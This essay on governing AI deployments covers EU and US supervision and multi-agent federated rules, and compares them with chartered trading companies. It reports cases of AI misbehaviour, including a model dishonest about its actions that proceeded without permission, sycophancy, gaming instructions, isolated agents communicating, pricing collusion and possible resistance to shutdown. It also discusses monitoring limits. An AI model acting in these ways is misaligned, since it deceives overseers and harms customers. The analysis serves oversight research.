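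A scheme is harder to change, though. If each of thirty members has a 95 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, and they decide independently, the amendment has only a 21 per cent chance of unanimous approval. Majority voting avoids this, but a member may then have to follow a rule it voted against. The body that runs the scheme also becomes a new centre with its own interests.

### How federated governance works

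*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term *federated governance* for an arrangement in which several organisations run their own AI agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The members may write the rules together, or a mediator, such as an online marketplace, may set them. Federated governance lies between a single organisation controlling every agent and the open internet, where agents deal with unknown parties under no common rules.

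The controls belong to three layers, and different people can act on each.

| Layer | Who acts | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Each member, over its own agents | Limits on an agent's permissions; human approval of large purchases |
| Agreement | The members together, or the mediator | Shared definitions; compulsory joint tests; incident reports; a way to settle disputes |
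| Infrastructure | Whoever operates the shared systems | Common message formats; logs that reveal tampering; quotas; automatic cut-offs |

The repair-price fault needs a remedy in the agreement, because shared software can reject a message without a price but can't detect whether the sender meant "price" to include tax. Reid and colleagues call this mismatch semantic divergence and recommend that members agree on what important terms mean. Joint tests on a few invented claims with known answers could also expose the difference before any customer lost money.

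An agreement without infrastructure to enforce it relies on members to keep their word. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI by releasing a model on servers it controlled.

Mistakes are also harder to undo when they involve another organisation. In one of the Australian report's examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller has accepted it and may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before it commits, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period.

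To investigate a failure, someone has to combine records that each member keeps separately. The proposed solution is a shared log in which each member cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature shows that the member stands by the record but doesn't prove that the record is true, so back-checks would still be necessary.

Members' interests can diverge even if nobody cheats. If their agents share a fixed daily allowance of computing, each agent does best by using as much as it needs, and together they may use up the allowance by noon. Voluntary restraint tends to fail because members who hold back lose out to those who don't. Reid and colleagues therefore favour quotas or prices that the infrastructure enforces, along with automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high. They recommend keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't exploit them, but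 this secrecy also makes it harder for members to check that the operator treats everyone equally.

An outcome that benefits every member at the expense of outsiders is harder to deal with. For example, pricing agents in a marketplace can each learn that competitors match any price cut, and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after stations in markets with two or three competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but language-model agents have behaved similarly in simulations.

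Under the proposed remedy, rules would require members to monitor their own agents and share the results, while the operator would watch for matching price movements across the marketplace. But members who profit from high prices have little reason to write such rules, and a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also profits from high prices. A competition authority with legal powers may be the only body that has both the means and a reason to intervene.

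Reid and colleagues explicitly leave out cases where the people behind the agents break the agreed rules. Their framework is therefore more useful for accidents and unplanned behaviour than for a broker who deliberately underpays claims. Much of their evidence also comes from simulations, since few organisations yet let their agents deal directly with each other at large scale.

### Who supervises AI in the European Union

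The EU began enforcing large parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The EU is a kind of federation, except that the agreement between members is a law and they can't choose which parts to follow. The act divides supervision according to what the AI is and who provides or uses it.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| A system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions |
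| AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Most other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI in the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

A *market surveillance authority* is a national body that checks whether products on sale follow the rules and can order their withdrawal. Under the AI Act, these authorities can also demand documents, data sets and, under certain conditions, source code.

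The AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It still needs national authorities for some tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate but can't use physical coercion itself.

The original AI Act already envisaged the AI Office supervising systems whose provider had also built the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus, July's package of amendments, made that authority exclusive. According to a European Parliament summary, the package also extended the authority to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group.

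CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the uses of AI that national authorities still supervise, including AI in certain regulated products, some high-risk uses, and AI for law enforcement, border management, courts and some financial institutions. For example, the national financial supervisor would normally still oversee a bank's credit-scoring system.

This division can give almost identical systems different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a travel assistant that a developer builds on its own model and sells, while a national authority supervises a similar assistant that a start-up builds on the same model. The AI Office is likely to understand the developer's product better because it also supervises the model. But a fault in that product could also affect the start-up's customers, so the two supervisors would have to share what they learn.

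### How many European authorities are in place

Governments had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. The April 2026 version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those designations were still awaiting final adoption.

By November, fifteen months after the deadline, 16 countries had still not met it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Politico. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not designated an authority, and the other ten had made only a provisional decision. That leaves 11 countries with a final decision.

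The delay affects ordinary people as well as companies. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had no national supervisor or complaints route when EU enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that delays in setting up national governance made compliance more burdensome than expected.

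The law firm CMS gives a very different figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It counts existing regulators of products and sectors that gain powers under the act, as well as newly designated bodies. They include a workplace-safety division in northern Finland, Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. CMS also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland alone had designated some 15 authorities. A country can therefore have many regulators with some responsibility for AI without having finally decided who leads them.

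With so many authorities, interpretations of the same rule may differ. Experts in a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI under the act. If one country restricts a system, another country or the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified. A board with one representative per country is meant to prevent such conflicts by encouraging consistent enforcement.

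It is too early to judge how well the division works. The main rules on high-risk systems, which will give national authorities much of their work, don't apply until December 2027. The AI Office has been more active, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Central rules for US federal agencies

Within the US government, the centre is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and sets many of their management rules. OMB can't run an agency's AI systems or dismiss the agency's staff, but agencies have to follow its instructions. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 replaced one from the Biden administration. In December 2025, memorandum M-26-04 added rules on buying language models without replacing M-25-21.

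M-25-21 requires each agency to name a chief AI officer, who both promotes the use of AI and manages its risks. The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or someone of similar rank. These boards can settle disputes between departments, but they aren't outside the line of management because their members help to run the agency.

Most US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and publish a version of it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory, so the central list leaves out some of the government's most dangerous uses.

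Stricter rules apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

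An agency could argue that a benefits system isn't high-impact because an employee signs every refusal, so the system's output isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. It could argue this even if the employee almost always accepts what the system recommends. To judge that argument, OMB would need to know how often staff overrule the system, and an inventory entry may not include that figure.

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days of granting the waiver, and the agency must publish a summary. Reporting afterwards saves time in an emergency, but it lets an official whose job includes promoting the use of AI decide when to relax the safeguards.

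### What auditors found in the inventories

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found serious gaps in the AI inventories that agencies filed under earlier rules. *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) examined 23 agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but fifteen of those twenty had incomplete or inaccurate entries.

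A smaller GAO audit, published in 2024, looked at AI for cybersecurity in the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two such uses, but officials told the auditors that one of them wasn't AI. So an inventory can wrongly include uses as well as omit them.

Later figures suggest that an annual list also goes out of date quickly. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. If the total grows steadily at that rate, a list that is complete in January will cover about 72 per cent of uses by July and just over half by the following January. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. In that case, lists go out of date more slowly, but the 2023 lists were less complete than they seemed.

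These audits mostly examined what agencies had declared. OMB could estimate what was left out by comparing each inventory with software invoices, as the insurer did with its register.

### Reaching across borders

A government that can't give orders to a foreign organisation can sometimes control something the organisation needs. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

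The rule gives Washington influence over data centres it doesn't run, but it depends on those data centres knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company could try to rent through an intermediary in a third country. The effect could still be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these data centres entirely. Controlling chips limits how much computing a company can do, but reveals little about how safely it uses the models it builds.

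The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security relies on consent instead. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The 16 signatories would have needed 120 two-party agreements to make the same promises to each other.

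The Paris Call sets no deadlines, unlike the incident laws of the EU, California and New York, and it sets no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so members can't count on an alert if one of Google's models causes an incident. An alert from OpenAI or Anthropic could still help members look for the same fault in their own systems.

### Central or local supervision

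Central supervision suits work that requires rare technical skills. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff in July. An equal split among the member states would give each country 1.3 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

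Low pay makes it hard for the AI Office to recruit senior technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for these roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also blamed pressure to balance nationalities and slow recruitment, which led some candidates to take other jobs while they waited.

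National authorities face the same shortage. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. If every country tries to build its own team of model evaluators, they will compete with Brussels and one another for the same few people.

A single supervisor also gives companies one interpretation of the rules. Without that, the insurer, which operates in a dozen countries, might have to change the same system several times. But a mistake by the single supervisor affects every country at once, whereas a national authority's mistake may affect only its own market, and other authorities can see the results before they make the same decision.

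The argument for local supervision is strongest when the danger comes from how people use a system. CMS argues that nobody can now regulate banking without regulating the AI that banks use, so the banking supervisor should do both. An insurance supervisor in Lisbon can read a Portuguese policy, knows how claims staff work and may have heard similar complaints about other insurers, while an expert on language models in Brussels would have to learn all that first.

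Local bodies may also have more legitimacy. People can complain in their own language to an authority whose government they can vote out, and a national court can review the authority's decisions. These advantages depend on there being an authority, which several EU countries don't yet have, and on it being independent of a government that may be using the AI system itself.

The EU broadly supervises AI models centrally and their uses locally, which takes advantage of both central and local knowledge. But some faults appear only when a model is put to a particular use. The AI Office might test a model and find nothing wrong, and a Portuguese supervisor might find an insurance broker's instructions to the model reasonable, yet the model could misread those instructions when a claim involves two policies. To find such a fault, the AI Office could help write test cases, and the Portuguese supervisor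 could have the broker run them on its live system.

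## Where comparisons with trading companies and empires fail

A fault in one AI model can appear at every office that uses it. The East India Company had different governors in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, so it did not have this problem. Only some lessons from the chartered companies still apply despite differences like this, so each feature of the comparison needs to be tested separately.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with four technologies whose governance people had already proposed copying: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer lists how each resembles AI and how it differs, and examines which of those features made its governance succeed or fail. Nuclear controls had some success because governments could monitor physical things, such as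 fissile material and weapons tests. US export controls on encryption did not stop it from spreading, because software is easy to copy. Voluntary limits on genetic engineering held in the 1970s, when researchers agreed about the risks, but weakened as that agreement did. Vermeer concludes that none of the four matches AI perfectly, and that each is a guide only to the kinds of AI that share its important features.

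### Speed, testing and records

A message from Lisbon reaches head office in seconds, while one from Calcutta took about half a year to reach London. But an AI deployment can still make more decisions before it gets an answer. An official in Calcutta who made five important decisions a day and waited a year for instructions would have made 1,825 in the meantime. A system that settles a claim every ten seconds makes that many in about five hours. If head office takes a day to answer a warning, the system will have settled 8,640 claims by then.

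Speed makes human oversight harder because people still need time to judge a warning. But the number of decisions overstates the problem, because most decisions about claims are small and head office can reopen them, whereas a governor could start a war in an afternoon. Some limits also work as fast as the system does, such as a software-enforced cap that stops an excessive payment without waiting for head office.

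The clearest advantage of AI is that it can be tested before it is deployed. The East India Company could read a candidate's references, but it couldn't put him through a thousand trial years in Madras and count how often he lied. A developer can do something close to that with a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would push ahead without asking permission. The Company's directors would have worried about the same faults in a governor, but would have learned of them only after he had sailed.

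Testers mostly find the problems they thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The insurer would also have to test the Lisbon deployment with Lisbon's own instructions.

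Better records also make AI easier to oversee. Kolt points out that, besides the automatic logs, developers can read the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, which no company could do with a governor. However, that reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, and there can be more of it than anyone has time to read.

The Hudson's Bay Company also had control over its posts because its ships brought their supplies and took away their furs. A developer has tighter control over models that run on its own servers, but not over open-weight models. The history of encryption is a better guide to open-weight models than the history of the fur trade. Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

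### An agent with nothing to lose

The East India Company kept many of its servants in line by allowing them to trade privately and threatening them with dismissal. Neither would have any effect on an AI model, which has no salary, bond or career. This makes oversight harder because head office can't deter the model, but easier because the model has no cargo to smuggle and no fortune to take home.

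An AI agent can still do something other than what head office wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces this partly to gaps in what head office writes down and sees. An agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved, because that satisfies the instruction as written. It may also act on information that head office never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a supplier's web page. Neither fault involves a motive, so the remedies are better instructions and tighter control over what the agent reads.

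Future agents may respond to something more like a career. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an AI agent that works for the same person over a long period and whose behaviour can depend on incentives such as tenure. The evidence so far is thin, because the experiment with real language models used 60 tasks and two models, ran each combination once and involved no money. The paper claims only that an agent's behaviour may vary as if it wanted tenure or felt loyalty, not that it does. It also warns that its results on checking agents assume that an agent can't influence which check it will face. Trading companies' audits had the same weakness whenever a manager knew which books the auditors would open.

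Staff at a branch still have wages and reputations, so the history of trading companies and empires applies to them with few changes. But faults in the staff and faults in the AI system need different remedies. Docking a manager's bonus won't fix a model that misreads policies, and if the fault was in the manager's instruction, the manager could write it again after the model is retrained. As offices replace clerks with software, the history will apply to less of their work.

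### When every branch fails at once

A war or credit crisis could hit several trading posts at once, but one dishonest manager did not make the others dishonest. AI deployments that run the same model are more exposed to *shared failure*, in which many of them fail at once from a common cause.

Imagine a company with 100 branches, each with a 1 per cent chance of a harmful fault in any week. The expected number of faults is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a week, whether or not the branches fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them fail in the same week is

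C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k branches out of 100. Adding up the results for every k above 10 gives about 0.000000006. More than ten branches would fail together about six times in a billion weeks, or once in three million years. If all 100 run the same model and one shared trigger causes every fault, all of them fail in 1 per cent of weeks, about once in two years.

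| | Independent faults | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults a week | 1 | 1 |
| Weeks with at least one fault | 63% | 1% |
| Weeks with more than ten faults | About 6 in a billion | 1% |
| Chance of a whole year without a fault | Practically zero | 59% |

In the last row, where the trigger is shared, the company is more likely than not to get through its first year without a fault. A head office that judges the system by its record may then conclude that it is much safer than it is.

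Most companies would fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk makes widespread failures much more common. Suppose a tenth of each branch's risk comes from a shared trigger, so that all 100 branches fail together one week in a thousand. More than ten branches would then fail in the same week about once in 19 years, instead of once in three million years.

The sharing that spreads a fault also makes it easier to repair, because engineers who find a flaw in one copy can fix it in all of them. If each diagnosis takes an engineer three days, independent faults require an average of three days' work every week, while a shared trigger requires the same work about once in two years. When the East India Company discovered how one official was cheating, it could write a new rule, but it couldn't make every other official honest.

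Which arrangement is better depends on whether a failure does more harm when many other branches have already failed. Suppose the company has enough spare staff to run ten of its 100 branches by hand. It could cope with independent faults almost indefinitely, but a shared failure would leave 90 branches without cover, and their requests for help would overload head office's reviewers. The difference may be tolerable for refused claims that staff can reopen later. It would matter much more to hospitals that normally send patients to one another when a system fails.

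No trading company could have replaced all its agents in a day, or ever gave them all the same new fault in a day. An AI developer can spread both a fault and its repair across a model's deployments about that quickly. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its model too flattering, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

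Shared faults can take much longer to recognise when they arrive at different times. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, and reversed this after 34 days. A bug introduced on 26 March kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning and lasted 15 days. An instruction of 16 April to keep answers short lasted four days, and lowered quality by 3 per cent in later tests. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline that was hard to tell from normal variation.

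A centre can also distribute a bad tool everywhere and leave it there. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports that Starbucks withdrew an AI stock-checking tool from all its locations after staff complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk. One decision removed the tool everywhere, but that decision came nine months after the company began introducing it.

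### Why more suppliers may not mean more independence

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect all these fields. Buying models from several developers protects against one company's outage or botched update, but probably less well against errors of judgement, because separately developed models tend to make the same mistakes.

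*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Letting five models vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. For example, if five models were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. If voting brought half that improvement, the majority would be wrong 5.4 per cent of the time.

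This may get worse as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. One possible reason is that strong models no longer make the easy mistakes, so the errors that remain are on hard cases that they all get wrong. The paper compares the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs that followed similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the stock market. Those programs were much simpler than language models, so the danger doesn't depend on advanced AI.

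The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of safety, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave. The insurer could run two models on 1,000 old claims whose correct answers it knows. If each model got 50 wrong and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only two or three claims. If they were both wrong on 20, the second model would be a weak substitute for the first and a weak reviewer of its work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about software security, where a model is likely to overlook the flaws it tends to write.

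Using a variety of models can also lead to more mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical study of what happens when everyone uses the same algorithm, argues that several algorithms provide better information than one, provided the one is no better than any of the others. If the best claims model is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its rivals 4 per cent, offices that switch to the rivals will make twice as many mistakes in an ordinary week. The study also questions a common objection to uniformity, that it makes people more likely to be turned down everywhere they apply.

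The insurer might do better to run its best model at most offices and a different one at a few. Those few offices could keep working if the best model failed at all the others, and any difference between their results and the rest would be an early sign of trouble. Releasing updates gradually would help too.

### Whether abler agents are harder to control

Economic theory explains much of the chartered companies' experience, but their agents were about as clever as their directors. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the theory is useful for understanding agents much more capable than the people they serve.

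The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as a low number of complaints, until people gradually lost control of society. The economist Robin Hanson's 2019 reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats this as a prediction about *agency rents*, the extra that agents can earn because nobody can see everything they know and do. Research on agency has found many things that increase these rents or make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Greater intelligence is not among them, and economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents yet predict modest losses.

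Hanson finds it plausible that a principal's losses from imperfect control of an agent grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agent's work. If an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10, the principal keeps 90. With an agent ten times as productive, the principal would lose 100 out of 1,000 and keep 900. The principal would be worse off than with the weaker agent only if the loss exceeded 910. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers, and argues that anyone who thinks AI is different has to show why.

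Economists mostly study agents whom a court can punish, so the modest losses in their models may depend as much on strong courts as on the agents. Some rulers could not punish their agents. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II made the East India Company his revenue collector in Bengal in return for a yearly tribute. Within a few years the company stopped paying, and the emperor could not force it to. If institutions could not detect or punish a powerful AI system's abuses, the economists' models would offer little reassurance.

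These cases don't settle the matter either, because adult rulers have also lost their thrones to their ministers. Showing whether a gap in ability made betrayal more likely would require comparing how often it happened to child rulers and to adult ones, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate either rate.

The assumptions behind the models limit what either side can conclude from them. Most assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if it can't see which one the agent takes. Many researchers worry about AI accidents in which the agent does something nobody had thought of, which these models rule out. Few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Most also assume that contracts can be enforced. Small changes in the models' assumptions can reverse their results. The models estimate how much an agent can keep for itself, but not what it might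 later do with the money or influence.

Hanson is therefore right that the research doesn't predict disaster, but few studies have examined the situation in which people fear one, so the lack of such a prediction is weak evidence either way. Competition could even make AI agents cheaper to control than people, since a developer can copy a good agent at little cost and easily replace any single copy.

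A centre can still use Hanson's list as a set of warning signs. Logs make an AI agent's actions less hidden than a governor's, and a customer can often change suppliers. Coordination between agents is more troubling. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents meant to be isolated have communicated with one another.

### Kolt on incentives, monitoring and enforcement

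Kolt's doubts about agency theory are more practical, and they apply to AI agents of ordinary ability. Employers have traditionally relied on incentives before and during the work, monitoring during it, and penalties afterwards. Kolt argues that each may work poorly on AI.

Incentives work only if the agent cares about its own money or freedom. Developers might be able to build an AI agent that does, but that could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Incentives can also fail to address the actual problem, because AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. SAN recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after flying, although the airline's policy required approval before travel.

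Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work faster than people can follow, and some decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard for anyone to judge at the time. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that it is circular to ask people to check systems designed to outperform them. AI monitors could keep up, but they may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. If having AI monitors leads people to trust the agents more, a failure could also do more damage.

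The comparison is weakest for penalties. A fine or a prison sentence won't deter a system that values neither money nor liberty, and a bad reputation may not deter it either. Switching the system off still prevents further harm, but it can disrupt a bank or hospital that depends on the system, and a sufficiently capable system might resist.

Kolt's argument is strong on penalties but weaker on monitoring, because Kolt accepts that AI agents can keep better records than people and that researchers can run experiments on them that they couldn't run on staff. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is more hopeful about incentives. It also recommends restricting what an agent can do. Such restrictions work whether or not the agent cares about rewards, so a centre can set a payment cap, for example, without first settling the theoretical dispute.

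Penalties can still affect the model indirectly, because a company that customers or courts punish has a reason to retrain or restrict its system.

### Control for whose benefit

These historical measures of control don't show how the people who trapped furs, grew spices or paid taxes fared, and no change in technology would remove that limit. Economists judged the Hudson's Bay Company's control by whether its managers served the shareholders in London. The Dutch records show how many seafarers deserted, and the main measure of British governors was the revenue they raised.

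Directors of the East India Company who judged Bengal by its revenue would have thought it well run, even after the famine of 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the province's governor, told the directors in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, an estimate that historians have since questioned. He also told them that net revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine, because officials had kept it up by violent means.

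Tighter control makes such harm worse when the centre's own orders are bad. Suppose head office, not the Lisbon manager, orders every office to refuse claims without photographs, and 10,000 honest claims a month fall under the rule. If a tenth of the clerks ignore it, about 1,000 of those customers get their money. A model that follows the rule exactly refuses all 10,000. Clerks who disobey can be careless or prejudiced as well as kind, so head office has good reasons to want consistency. But consistency removes a protection policyholders once had, so the insurer should provide another.

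Kolt asks a related question about whose interests an AI agent should serve. An agent that serves only its user could harm others. For example, an agent that runs an online shop entirely for its owner's benefit might charge some customers unfairly or buy goods that do great environmental damage. The developer may also expect the agent to serve the developer's commercial interests. Kolt thinks AI agents should take account of a wider range of interests, but doesn't claim to know how to balance them.

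To begin measuring what its customers care about, the insurer could have outside reviewers check a random sample of refused claims each month and report how many it should have paid. That figure would rise if every office followed a bad rule, whereas a count of broken rules would not. Policyholders would also need a right of appeal to someone whose pay doesn't depend on keeping payouts low.

### Which lessons carry over

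| Lesson from the companies and empires | Does it hold for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rely on a branch's account of itself | Carries over | Staff still choose what to report, and logs help only if the branch can't alter them |
| Make a post worth keeping, so that dismissal deters | Carries over for staff | Managers still have jobs to lose |
| Let people with no stake in the result make appointments | Carries over | Executives can favour an AI system they chose as well as a manager they chose |
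| Settle disputes at the centre and send one instruction | Carries over | Staff may pass conflicting orders on to the system |
| Choose agents carefully before they leave | Needs changing | The centre can test a model far more thoroughly than a person, but must test it with the branch's own instructions |
| Give distant agents wide discretion because orders arrive late | Needs changing | Orders now arrive at once, but the system may act thousands of times before anyone decides; it needs limits set in advance |
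| Control the ships | Needs changing | Servers take the place of ships, but open-weight models can run without the developer's |
| Discipline the agent through pay, bonds and dismissal | Fails for the AI system | It has no money or career to lose |
| Expect branches to go wrong one at a time | Fails where they share a model | One trigger can strike them all, though one repair can also fix them all |
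| Judge control by the owners' results | Fails, as it did in Bengal | It leaves out the people whom the decisions affect |
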